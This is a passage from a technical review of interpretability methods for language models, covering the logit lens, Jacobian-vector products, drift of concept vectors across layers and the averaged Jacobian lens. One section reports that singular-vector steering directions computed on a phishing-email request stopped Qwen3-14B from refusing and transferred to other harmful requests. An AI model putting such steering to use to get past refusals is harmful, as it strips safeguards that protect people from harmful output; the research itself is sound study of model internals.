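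The logit lens fails in the same way. Suppose the output comes two layers after the injection, with no normalisation, and two tokens have unembedding rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Applied at the source layer, the lens predicts that the first token's score will rise by 1 and the second's will stay the same. Instead, the first falls by 0.63 and the second rises by 2.16.

### How far real directions drift

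D can turn as the layers process it. A concept's own direction can also change between layers, so that a vector built at layer 20 differs from one built from the same texts at layer 10. These two kinds of drift need not match, as Sinii and colleagues showed with steering vectors. Most published figures describe drift in the concept's direction, which is easier to measure because it needs no injection.

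In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) built vectors for mathematical concepts such as "group" and "metric space" in four models. Each vector was the average residual stream at the last token of 35 to 90 texts about the concept, minus the average over all concepts. A concept's vectors at adjacent layers had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, so the direction turned by about 27° per layer. The similarity decayed over about 10 or 11 layers.

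Gangloff then repeated the measurement with pseudo-concepts, each built from 90 texts drawn at random from the whole collection. These drifted at the same rate as the real concepts, so the drift seems to be a property of the stream rather than of the concepts. But the relations between concepts hardly changed across layers. The table of pairwise similarities at one layer had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the table at another.

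If directions move while their relations stay fixed, they must largely move together. To test this, Gangloff fitted a rotation-like map between layers on three quarters of the concepts and used it to predict the vectors of the rest. For layers four apart, the predictions had a cosine of 0.79 to 0.91 with the true vectors, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 when the earlier layer's vectors were used unchanged. At a cosine of 0.58, projecting onto the earlier direction would show a 42% loss for a vector that had kept its full length. A single linear map for all concepts corrects much of that apparent loss.

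*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* found much faster drift. The absolute cosine between a steering direction's versions at two different layers was about 0.5 when the layers were two apart, and close to the level of random directions when they were eight apart. This happened in all four models tested. The one exception was a vector called Risk-Persona, which kept its direction across far more layers. Absolute values also hide reversals, since cosines of −0.5 and 0.5 are both recorded as 0.5.

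If Gangloff's vectors turned in unrelated directions at each step, their cosines would multiply, giving about 0.79 at two layers. This is well above 0.5, and neither paper isolates the cause of the gap. The most likely explanation is how the vectors were built. Gangloff averaged over dozens of texts that varied in subfield, difficulty and style. Many of the risk directions came from much narrower material, such as eight rounds of one card game or 16 neutral snippets of text. A vector built from so few contexts may carry details of their wording that later layers quickly replace. Risk-Persona fits this explanation because it averages over 120 of the model's own responses for each side of the contrast.

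Centring, which means subtracting the average over all concepts, also affects what a drift figure measures. When Gangloff subtracted a single baseline collection of texts instead, vectors for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.68 to 0.84 because they shared a large component. Drift measured on such vectors would mostly reflect that component. The risk study generally subtracts the opposite pole of each contrast, for instance cautious instructions from reckless ones. This removes what the poles share but leaves any other difference between them, such as an instruction to choose large numbers.

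The effect of noise is harder to judge. Gangloff used the same texts at every layer, so the same sampling noise carries over from layer to layer and makes a concept's direction look more stable. Vectors built from two halves of a concept's texts agreed only to about 0.70 in the middle layers. Vectors from adjacent layers agree better than this, which would be surprising if their noise were independent. The pseudo-concepts are almost entirely sampling noise, and their directions persisted across layers just as well.

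A few extreme entries in the stream can also dominate a cosine. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of the stream, which describes the directions it varies along, across the layers of Pythia 12B. Two outlier dimensions that appeared at layer 4 dominated the comparison, and removing them revealed a smooth drift with depth. A drift figure therefore needs at least an outlier check and a pseudo-concept baseline before anyone applies it to another model.

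### Whether an additive stream justifies the shortcut

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* justifies its comparisons across layers on the grounds that the residual stream is additive. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* rejects this inference. The note accepts that a late stream is a weighted sum of all the earlier block outputs, with every weight equal to one. But the activations of a network without skip connections are also a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with a weight of one on the most recent layer's output and zero on the rest. Being a weighted sum therefore can't be what makes a transformer's middle layers readable.

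The note applies the same argument to the logit lens. The model's scores depend almost linearly on its last layer, but reading its next word from a middle layer would also require a linear relation between that layer and the last one. The nonlinear blocks in between rule this out.

The identity readout is accurate only if the changes in later block outputs add little along other directions and don't cancel v. Linearity doesn't guarantee this, since the layers in the rotation example are linear and the readout still gives the wrong sign.

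The comparison with networks that lack skip connections goes slightly too far. The Jacobian of a transformer layer is the identity plus the Jacobian of whatever its blocks add, while a layer without skip connections has no identity term. The identity term gives some reason to expect part of v to persist, but the other term could still outweigh it over ten or twenty layers. The note similarly suggests that additive edits often work because skip connections make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow of information.

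### Where the logit lens works

The logit lens is most reliable near the output, where it skips few blocks. Sinii and colleagues applied the unembedding directly to a steering vector trained at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, omitting the normalisation. The best-matching token was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. Appending "To" to each prompt without steering the model raised accuracy in mathematics by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector itself, so the readout had identified most of the vector's effect.

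When one more block follows the vector, the lens misses part of its effect. The same researchers took the vector trained at the penultimate layer and added it after the final block instead of before it. This kept its direct effect on the unembedding, the only part the lens measures, but accuracy fell because the vector also worked through the final block's MLP.

In earlier layers, how well the lens works depends on the model. Belrose and colleagues report that it works reasonably well for GPT-2, where successive readings converge on the final prediction. On a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses the lens only in the last ten layers because early readings can be poorly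 calibrated.

The lens is also biased towards some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many positions in GPT-Neo-2.7B and compared them with the model's average output. In most layers, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits, while the divergence between the average outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters was 0.0068 bits. One likely cause of the bias is that the outputs of later blocks don't average to zero, so the final layer normally receives a constant contribution that the lens leaves out.

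This bias should affect paired runs less. If later blocks add the same vector b to both streams, b cancels when we subtract the scores, apart from a small effect through the normalisation. Rotation doesn't cancel, because it acts on D itself. A lens may therefore be usable for differences even if it looks badly biased on single runs, but sensible readings on single runs don't guarantee that it will show the direction of a change correctly.

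The paired run shows that the injection caused the difference in scores but, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model might not use a decoded token. Testing whether it does still requires removing the decoded direction and observing the output.

### What a low reading can mean

A projection close to zero is compatible with at least three outcomes. Later blocks may have cancelled the change, turned it towards another direction, or moved it to another token. The length of D at every position, which the paired run already provides, separates them. Suppose v had length 10 and the projection at the source position is now 1. The following invented values would point to different explanations:

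| What happened | Length of D at the source position | Cosine with v there | Length of D at a later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Rotated | 12 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Moved to another token | 1.2 | 0.83 | 9 |

Attention copies information without deleting the original, so copying alone doesn't lower the reading at the source. The last row requires both that a head write a version of the change at the later position and that some block cancel the original at the source. If the experimenter reads only the final token, a low value may mean that the change hasn't arrived there yet, or that it arrived along a different direction.

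Real cases will often be mixtures, and the lengths mean little without the stream's own length and the random-vector controls beside them.

When the lengths suggest rotation, the experimenter can repeat the run on many prompts to check whether the change turns the same way each time. The experimenter averages D over the prompts at the reading layer and takes the cosine of each prompt's D with that average. Sinii and colleagues measured this cosine token by token and found that it fell at first and then rose again in later layers, so the differences had spread out and then partly converged. If the cosine with the average is high but the cosine with v is low, the layers turn the change in much the same way across contexts, and a single fixed matrix may be able to correct the readout. If both are low while D remains long, the turn depends on the context, and the readout has to depend on the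 prompt too.

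## Jacobians computed on a single prompt

A Jacobian computed on the prompt itself can correct for a change in direction that depends on the context, because its derivatives reflect the attention weights and active neurons for that text. But for a model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers, the Jacobian between two layers has almost 17 million entries. Most methods therefore compute only its product with a single vector, without building the full matrix.

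### Pushing forward and pulling back

The forward product, J(l→m) v, which software libraries call a Jacobian-vector product, gives the injected vector's transported direction at the reading layer. The backward product, J(l→m)ᵀ u, or vector-Jacobian product, starts from a direction u at the reading layer, such as a token's unembedding row. It gives the source-layer direction in which a change of a given length moves the reading-layer stream furthest along u.

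In the two-number network from the first section, the Jacobian at the unaltered stream has rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). Pushing v = (1, 0) forward gives (0.5, 0), and pulling u = (1, −1) back gives (0.5, −1). Either way, the predicted rise in the token's score is 0.5.

To first order, injecting (2, −1) produces u = (1, −1) at the reading layer. This direction comes from applying the inverse of the Jacobian to u. The pulled-back direction, (0.5, −1), comes from applying the transpose, and injecting it produces (0.25, −1). *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) uses the inverse to find the early change that reproduces a desired later one, and shows that this change is unique whenever the inverse exists. The pulled-back direction raises the score more per unit of length, by 1.12 compared with 0.89 for the inverse direction.

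*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the backward product to find which input tokens matter to a prediction. For each token, this length is the furthest that a perturbation of length 1 could move the output along u, to first order. In a Llama 3.2 model, the method traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". To predict the effect of a particular perturbation v, one takes the inner product of the backward product with v instead.

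The KL divergence needs a different formula, because its first derivative is zero at the unaltered run. Liu and colleagues derive the second-order term:

KL ≈ ½ (Jv)ᵀ F (Jv), with F = Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)U

Here J runs from the source to the final normalised state, U is the unembedding and p contains the unaltered probabilities. The formula is half the variance of the predicted logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. In the earlier example, where two tokens went from probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, it gives 0.077 nats if the logit changes are known exactly, compared with a true value of 0.09.

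### What the products cost

| Quantity | Method | Cost on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| J v | forward-mode differentiation, or two backward passes in succession | a small, fixed number of passes |
| J v, approximately | runs with +εv and −εv | two forward passes |
| Jᵀ u at every earlier layer and position | ordinary backpropagation | one forward and one backward pass |
| the whole of J, for one reading position | one backward pass per row | as many backward passes as the stream has dimensions |

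Deep-learning software is built to compute the backward product, Jᵀu, because training uses it. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) describes a standard way to get the forward product, Jv, with the same software. The program computes Jᵀu with u left as a variable, takes the dot product of the result with v, and differentiates that with respect to u. Since Jᵀu is linear in u, this gives exactly Jv. The method needs 32-bit arithmetic and a plain implementation of attention, because the faster fused versions don't support second derivatives.

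The forward product Jv saves no computation over a paired run, which takes one extra forward pass and gives the actual difference D. However, comparing Jv with D shows how much of the response is linear. The backward product does save computation, because one backward pass covers every candidate vector at every earlier layer and position.

Computing the whole matrix is feasible for smaller models. *JLence*, an open-source reimplementation of the Jacobian lens, took about 90 seconds to compute matrices for every layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a laptop, and about 20 minutes for a 9-billion-parameter one. It sums over positions and averages over a small set of texts, so one backward pass gives a row of every layer's matrix.

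### Across layers and positions

For a single position, the chain rule says that Jacobians multiply:

J(l→m) = J(m−1→m) ··· J(l+1→l+2) J(l→l+1)

In a prompt with several tokens, each attention block can also carry the change to later positions, but not to earlier ones. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) writes the Jacobian between two positions as a sum over all the paths connecting them, with one product of matrices for each path. Differentiation software computes this sum without listing the paths.

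*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a formula for the two ways in which an attention head spreads a small change from position j to a later position i. Leaving out normalisation, the head's part of the Jacobian is

A(i, j) W + (the changes in attention weights × the value vectors) W′

where A(i, j) is the attention that i pays to j, W converts the stream at j into the head's output, and W′ is the output part of that conversion. The first term copies the change forward with the attention weights fixed, and the second is the shift in those weights that Hahami and colleagues observed.

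To keep the matrices small, researchers often hold all the other tokens fixed. This is exact when the experimenter injects and reads at the same position, because a change there can't reach earlier tokens, and its effects on later tokens can't affect that position. But it removes every effect on later positions, so if the injection is in the middle of a prompt and the reading is at the final token, the predicted effect is zero. If the injection is at the final token, nothing is lost until the model generates new tokens, which attend to the altered one.

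A related error is to treat the final token's stream as the full state of the run when the change entered earlier. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) splits the change in output exactly into two parts: the effect of swapping the final token's stream while the rest of the context stays altered, and the effect of altering the rest while the final token's stream stays at its original value. Because of the second part, restoring only the final token's stream may not restore the original answer.

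### Checking the derivative against real perturbations

A finite-difference check compares the computed product with two actual runs:

J v ≈ (h(m) after adding εv − h(m) after subtracting εv) / 2ε

In the two-number network, any ε up to 0.5 gives the correct (0.5, 0). At ε = 1, the first run crosses the threshold of 1.5 and the formula gives (0.5, 0.25). Very small steps fail because the computer subtracts two nearly equal numbers, leaving mostly rounding error. *JLence* matched its Jacobians to within 0.5% to 2.1% on four models, but on Gemma-2-9B the error rose from 0.5% at a step of 0.1 to 7% at 0.01 and 33% at 0.001. A large error at one step size therefore doesn't prove that the derivative is wrong. A better check is to try several step sizes and look for a range where the answer stays constant.

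The check confirms that the derivative is correct, but the injection may still be too large for the derivative to predict its effect. If rᵢ is the part of layer i's response that its Jacobian missed, then for a change followed at one position

D(m) = J(l→m) v + Σᵢ J(i→m) rᵢ

Each layer's error enters the stream and passes through the remaining layers, which may amplify or shrink it. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) bounds each error by a constant times the squared length of the perturbation, so doubling the perturbation can quadruple the error. In Gemma-2-2B, the actual deviations stayed within the resulting bound at every layer. But the method also corrected the stream at every layer, which kept the deviations small, so this result is weak evidence about an injection that passes through twenty layers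 uncorrected.

Predictions can remain useful when the injection is large. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) steered 19 language models towards single words. In 18 of them, the steering was strong enough to make the chosen word the top prediction for at least 92% of the words tested. The paper used Jacobians averaged over prompts to predict how the other words' log-probabilities would shift. The predicted and measured shifts had a mean rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 when the words were shuffled. This shows that the order of the shifts was fairly predictable, but a rank correlation doesn't test their sizes.

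When D and Jv disagree, the experimenter can recompute the Jacobian at several points between the unaltered and altered streams. The average of Jv along that path equals D if the points are close enough together. In the two-number network, Jv is (0.5, 0) for the first half of the path and (0.5, 1) for the second half. The average is (0.5, 0.5), which is the difference measured in the paired run.

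### Predicting which layer responds most

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested whether much smaller matrices could predict the gain of an injection at every layer. They used three GPT-2 models and ten binary classification datasets, covering sentiment, toxicity, irony, hate speech, question answering and similar tasks. For each dataset, they built a concept vector at every layer from the last token's residual stream. They held the other tokens fixed and computed how each layer transforms a small change to the last token. Holding the other tokens fixed introduced no error because they also injected and read at the last token.

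At each layer, they kept only 32 directions of the stream. The first is the concept vector. To choose the other 31, they propagated concept vectors through Jacobians averaged over prompts and recorded the resulting vectors, so the 32 directions cover those that a steering change tends to reach. If P(l) holds these directions as columns, the layer's Jacobian J reduces to the 32-by-32 matrix P(l+1)ᵀ J P(l). Multiplying the reduced matrices from the injection to the last layer predicts how much the injection will change the final projection onto the concept. They did this for each prompt separately and averaged the predicted gains.

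For comparison, they added and subtracted 0.1 times the concept vector in the full model, on prompts not used for the predictions, and measured the same gain.

| Model | Mean rank correlation (Spearman) | Mean linear correlation (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Each correlation is between the predicted and measured gains across the layers of one model for one dataset, and the table shows the average over datasets. The best layer varied between tasks. In some tasks the gain rose almost steadily towards the output, while in others it levelled off across a range of middle and late layers. The 31 directions chosen by following the concept vectors also predicted the gains better than random directions did.

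The result is weaker evidence of linearity than it seems. An injection of length 0.1 is probably under 1% of the stream's length at most layers of GPT-2, well inside the plateaus that Heimersheim and Mendel found in the same model. The measured gain is therefore close to a derivative, and full Jacobians computed on the same prompts should predict it almost perfectly. The experiment mainly tests whether 32 directions are enough and whether the gains transfer to new prompts. Both hold in GPT-2-large, even though 32 directions are only 2.5% of the stream's dimensions. Agreement stayed high for injections of length up to 0.5, but even those are small relative to the stream.

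Correlations also ignore scale, so a prediction that is double the true value at every layer would still have a correlation of 1. On tasks where the gain rises steadily with depth, guessing that later layers respond more would give a nearly perfect rank correlation. The models have 12, 24 and 36 layers, so the correlation for the smallest model uses only 12 points and is the noisiest. Nettasinghe and Joseph interpret the trend as a sign that larger models are easier to approximate, but this remains a hypothesis because the evidence comes from three models in one family released in 2019.

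The predictions were also useful for dividing an injection among several layers. If hₗ is the predicted gain at layer l, the injection that reaches a given effect with the least energy (the sum of the squared injection sizes) has a size proportional to hₗ at each layer. In GPT-2-large, steering every layer equally usually took two to five times as much energy to reach the same effect, and steering only the last layer often took ten times as much.

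### What single layers do to a change

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed full Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They used the residual stream at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia texts. For each matrix they found the singular values, which are the gains along a set of perpendicular input directions. A change along each input direction comes out along a matching output direction. They measured how much the 64 most amplified input directions overlap with their output directions. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 by chance in Llama.

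In Llama the overlap was 0.04 at layer 2 and about 0.70 at layer 29. So the changes that early layers amplify most come out pointing in different directions, while those that late layers amplify most stay much closer to their original directions. Fernando and Guitchounts call the early layers "near-pure rotators", which is a little misleading because a pure rotation stretches nothing, and the gains of these layers differ by a factor of about a million between their strongest and weakest directions. The study also reports that about 98% of the eigenvalues form complex pairs, which indicate turning within a plane, but a matrix of the same size filled with independent random numbers would have about 99%.

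Late layers look symmetric mostly because they change the residual stream less. When the researchers subtracted the identity from the Jacobian, leaving only what the blocks add, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The size of this added part relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth. This helps explain why identity readouts work best near the output, though the added part is still substantial there.

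OLMo's public checkpoints span its training and include the random initial weights. With those weights, the overlap averaged 0.95 in the middle layers and 0.98 in the late ones. After training, it averaged 0.65 and 0.86. Training therefore made the layers rotate changes to the residual stream more, especially in the middle layers.

### The low-rank bottleneck

Multiplying the layers' Jacobians shows what happens to a small change over the whole network. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise the product by its effective rank:

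effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ²

where the σᵢ are the singular values. If two directions have equal gains and the rest have none, the effective rank is 2. With gains of 3 and 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the effective rank is 1.38. In Llama it was about 436 for the last layer alone and only 6.7 for all 32 layers. For Gemma's 42 layers it was 5.9.

Training produces most of this narrowing. The effective rank of OLMo's full product was about 326 before training and 42 after, a drop by a factor of about eight. The paper's description of a fall of two orders of magnitude is correct only if 42 is compared with the effective rank of the untrained network's last layer, about 4,006. The calculation kept at most 512 singular values for the full products and for Llama's last layer, so the values of 326 and 436 may be too low and the real drop larger.

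The researchers then altered the matrices to find the cause. A matrix's eigenvalues don't determine its gains, which are its singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 5) and (0, 0.5) has two eigenvalues of 0.5, but it turns (0, 1) into (5, 0.5) instead of halving it. Its singular values are about 5.05 and 0.05, so its effective rank is very close to 1. Replacing the 5 with 0 leaves the eigenvalues the same, but both gains become 0.5 and the effective rank rises to 2.

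Fernando and Guitchounts did the equivalent to every layer using the Schur decomposition, which rewrites a matrix so that its eigenvalues lie on the diagonal and all the one-way feeding from one direction into another lies above it. Removing the part above the diagonal raised the effective rank of Llama's full product from 7.1 to 45.4, while doubling that part lowered the rank to 2.5. Replacing it with random numbers of the same total size raised the rank to 216, so the effect depends on the part's learned arrangement as well as its size. In OLMo, the removal raised the rank from 55.5 to 314, close to that of the untrained network. Llama's rank recovered less fully, which suggests that its eigenvalues are also quite uneven.

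These ranks don't describe any single prompt. In the surgery, the researchers averaged each layer's Jacobian over the 1,000 texts, then multiplied the averages. They probably did the same for the main result, since the unaltered averages gave 7.1, close to 6.7. Averaging first can make the rank too low or too high. If a layer rotates changes by 90° one way on half the texts and 90° the other way on the rest, the rotations cancel, and the average loses directions that survive on every text. If half the texts keep only one direction through all the layers and the other half keep only another, the product of averages keeps both, so its rank is too high. Multiplying the matrices for each text before summarising them would show whether averaging distorted the reported ranks.

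The study also ran each block on a single token, which could attend only to itself. This departs further from the real network than holding the other tokens fixed. In a normal prompt, a token gives only part of its attention to itself, and a change to its stream can redirect the rest among earlier tokens. A token run alone always has an attention weight of 1 on itself, so the calculation exaggerates the copying term and omits the redirection. It also omits every route through later tokens. The paper's conclusion that the bottleneck limits how many features a forward pass can carry to the output is therefore too strong. Effective rank is also not a strict limit, because a direction with a tenth of the largest gain counts only a hundredth as much toward it but still transmits a tenth as much change.

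Even so, the narrowing appears in all three trained models and is much weaker in the untrained one. This suggests interpreting D with caution, because unrelated injections can become similar if only a few directions have large gains. Sinii and colleagues found high cosines at the last layer between differences from different source layers, which might partly reflect such a bottleneck rather than a shared meaning. Random injections would test this, because they should also converge if there is a bottleneck.

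### Exact reconstruction is not prediction

Unlike ordinary Jacobians, detached Jacobians reproduce the model's output exactly. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, runs the network normally but differentiates it while holding constant the divisor in each normalisation, the attention weights and the nonlinear factor in each MLP's gate. With these values fixed, the network is linear in its input, so multiplying the input embeddings by the resulting matrices gives the final state. In 32-bit arithmetic, the relative error was about one part in a million across several model families.

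A single gate shows why this doesn't help with perturbations. The Swish function, common in MLPs, multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = 2, the factor is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. The detached derivative treats the factor as constant, so it equals 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives the output exactly. If x rises to 3, the output rises by 1.096. The ordinary derivative, 1.091, predicts this rise almost exactly, but the detached derivative predicts 0.881, which is 20% too small.

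The other frozen parts also cause errors. When the normalisation's divisor is fixed, lengthening the stream without changing its direction appears to change the next block's input, but the real input stays the same. When the attention weights are fixed, the calculation misses any effect that works by redirecting attention. Golden says that the matrices are nearly exact only at the input where they were computed, and that they can be very different a short distance away. They are useful for a different purpose, breaking a given output down into contributions from each input token.

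Fernando and Guitchounts cite Golden's low-dimensional detached Jacobians in Llama 3.2 3B as support for their bottleneck. The agreement is suggestive, especially because the calculation includes the routes between tokens. But a detached Jacobian only has to map one input vector to one output vector, which a rank-1 matrix can do, so its low rank is weak evidence of how many different perturbations could pass through the layers.

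### Finding the most amplified direction

A small injected change should move the reading layer furthest when it follows the input direction with the largest singular value. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, use such directions as steering vectors and call the method Power Steering. It finds them by power iteration. Starting from a random vector x, it computes Jx, multiplies the result by Jᵀ to get Jᵀ(Jx), rescales this to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along every singular direction by the square of its singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates.

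For the matrix used above, with rows (0.5, 5) and (0, 0.5), one round takes (1, 0) to (0.25, 2.5), or about (0.10, 0.995) after rescaling. This is already very close to the direction with a gain of 5.05. In a language model, finding several directions at once takes the equivalent of about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, which is little enough compute to search every pair.

Ayyub and Strand used seven sets of questions about risky AI behaviour to compare three ways of steering Qwen3-14B: Power Steering, ordinary concept vectors, and MELBO, which runs its search on the full nonlinear network. Power Steering and MELBO both steered more strongly than concept vectors and transferred better between question sets. Power Steering came close to MELBO on the score of the first answer token, and was slightly worse when a language model judged whole answers. The derivatives at the unaltered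 run therefore identify much of what a search with larger steps would find, at least for these behaviours. They don't show how large an injection can be before the response stops being linear.

A concept vector's gain, ‖Jv‖/‖v‖, can be judged against the singular values of J. The largest singular value is the highest gain that any small vector can have between the two layers, and the root mean square of all of them is the typical gain of a random direction. A singular direction has no natural sign, so an experimenter who injects one should try both signs.

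### From one prompt to another

Ayyub and Strand computed Jacobians on a single request for a phishing email and found directions that stopped the model from refusing. These directions also worked on some other categories of harmful request, which suggests that the Jacobians for different prompts have something in common.

Skifstad and colleagues measured how similar Jacobians from different prompts are in Gemma-2-2B, comparing 50 at each layer on a scale from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts about one concept, it was more even across layers and about 0.5 in the middle. Their measure compares the strongest output directions and their gains but ignores the input directions. Two Jacobians that respond to different changes but produce output in the same directions with the same gains would therefore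 count as similar, so the effect of an injected vector may vary more between prompts than these figures suggest.

*How to track your tangent space* (2026) tests single-prompt Jacobians as vocabulary readouts and suggests that details of the context add noise to them. These details are noise to remove if a direction must have the same meaning on every prompt, but they are necessary for following one injection through one prompt because they help determine where the change goes.

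## The Jacobian lens: averaging over many prompts

The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians over many prompts, so that a direction gets the same reading regardless of the surrounding text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. They averaged because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes that general readiness with how the model is using a concept in that prompt.

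One of the paper's prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer "8", the model must first infer "spider" without saying it. A small push along the spider direction should raise the score of "8" on this prompt, but in a sentence about what webs consist of, the same push should raise "silk" instead. Suppose that on each of ten prompts the push raises "spider" by 0.5 and one other token, different each time, by 1. The other token ranks first on each prompt, but "spider" ranks first in the average, where it still has 0.5 and each of the others has 0.1.

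### Fitting the matrix

For each layer l, the lens is one square matrix:

J(l) = average over prompts and source positions t of Σ ∂h(L, t′)/∂h(l, t), summed over t′ ≥ t

Here L is the target layer, at or near the end of the network. The sum covers the present position and all later ones, because a change at one token can affect what the model says much later. In pseudocode, the fitting loop is:

```
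for each prompt:
    run the model, keeping the stream at every layer and position
    for i = 1 to d:                      # d = length of the stream
        S = sum over positions t' of entry i of the target-layer stream
        backpropagate from S to every layer
        for each layer l:
            row i of J(l, prompt) = average over t of the gradient at (l, t)
for each layer l:
    J(l) = average of J(l, prompt) over prompts
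```

Each prompt needs d backward passes, although software can run many of them together. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* reports the computation used for a large model with a stream of 6,144 numbers. In batches of 64, each prompt took 96 backward passes and about nine minutes on a machine with eight H200 GPUs. Two such machines processed 125 prompts each in 18.6 hours, and their matrices were averaged to produce the final lens. Already fitted lenses for many open models are available in *jacobian lens*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

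### From matrix to tokens

To read a stream vector h, the lens replaces all the layers up to the target with J(l) and then applies the model's own output steps:

lens(h) = softmax(U N(J(l) h))

As before, N is the final normalisation and U the unembedding, which the paper writes as W_U. The output is a ranked list of tokens that h tends to make the model produce, now or later.

The row of U J(l) that belongs to a token y is its J-lens vector at layer l:

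w(y) = J(l)ᵀ u(y)

The vector w(y) is the backward product from the previous section, averaged over contexts. The inner product w(y)·h gives token y's score before normalisation, so an experimenter interested in one concept needs only one vector. *REVEAL* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that in many models the final normalisation also multiplies each entry of the stream by a learned gain, which u(y) has to include. Otherwise, the inner products can rank the tokens differently from the full lens.

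### Settings and design choices

For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to pretraining data, with the penultimate layer as the target. A lens computed from ten prompts outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens, a linear map trained to match the model's final predictions. More prompts improved it only modestly. According to the documentation of *jacobian-lens*, the paper's companion code, about 100 prompts give a usable lens.

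The researchers compared several versions of the method by measuring how often a known but unspoken concept appeared among the top tokens, and how much the output changed when they removed that concept's J-lens vector from the residual stream.

| Choice | Alternative | Effect on Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer as target | final layer | sometimes more noise in the top tokens |
| Derivatives include changes in attention weights | attention weights held fixed | removing a J-lens vector can have a larger effect |
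| Present and later target positions | only the present one, or only later ones | little difference |
| Mean over prompts | median | little difference; the mean with a penultimate target was slightly better at finding concepts |
| All kinds of position | no early tokens, or none that precede punctuation | no meaningful improvement |

They suspect that the final block adds noise because it specialises in calibrating the next-token prediction. These choices make little difference when the lens is used to name concepts in an unaltered run, but the versions measure different things when it is applied to a perturbation. A lens with fixed attention weights misses the effects of redirected attention, as the detached Jacobian does. If the experimenter measures the output only at the source position, the present-only version matches the measurement, while the default also counts effects on later tokens.

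Published lenses also differ in their settings. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* targets the final block and excludes the first 16 positions of each text. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* targets the penultimate block and excludes the first four positions and the last one. The last position has no later tokens to affect, so its Jacobian contains only the effect on itself, and including it would move the average towards the identity.

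Mistakes in the implementation can be hard to see. The person who fitted the Olmo lenses went through four wrong versions, all of which gave plausible tokens. One of them recorded the stream entering each block instead of the stream leaving it. The result had a cosine of 0.96 with a published lens, which looks like noise but was really the neighbouring layer's matrix. Three checks catch most such errors:

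- With J set to the identity, the readout must equal the logit lens exactly.
- At the target layer, the fitted matrix must be the identity, or a known multiple of it.
- The derivatives must pass the finite-difference check from the previous section. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a relative error below one in a million in 64-bit arithmetic, after GPT-2's large late-layer values had made 32-bit arithmetic too coarse.

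Comparing two lenses by the cosine between their vectors is also misleading, because every J-lens vector contains a copy of the unembedding row that passes through the skip connections. In the Olmo comparison, which used random directions in place of unembedding rows, the vectors from an untrained network had a cosine of 0.509 with those from the fully trained one. Subtracting the original direction from each vector reduced the cosine to 0.008.

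### Reading a perturbation

The most direct way to apply the lens to a paired run is to read the difference vector D. The experimenter computes w(y)·D for every token and lists the highest and lowest scores. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reads directions this way. In an average context, the change would promote the highest-scoring tokens and suppress the lowest-scoring ones. The scores are not normalised, so doubling D doubles every score.

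The alternative is to apply the lens to the altered and unaltered streams and subtract their pre-softmax scores. As with the logit lens, the normalisation makes this differ from reading D. Suppose J(l) is the identity, the normalisation divides by length, and h = (3, 4). A token with unembedding row (1, 0) has a score of 3/5 = 0.6. If D = (0, −0.5), reading D gives this token a score of 0, but its normalised score rises to 0.65 because the altered stream (3, 3.5) is shorter. If D = (3, 4), reading D gives 3, while the normalised score stays at 0.6.

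For a small D, the two readings are related by

change in normalised score ≈ [w(y)·D − s(y) (n·J(l)D)] / ‖J(l)h‖

where n is J(l)h scaled to length 1 and s(y) is the token's score in the unaltered run. The subtracted term removes the part of the change that only lengthens the transported stream. The division makes the same D count for less where that stream is long. Reading D therefore shows which tokens the change itself favours, while subtracting two readouts estimates how much those tokens gain against everything else already in the stream. A report should say which of the two it gives.

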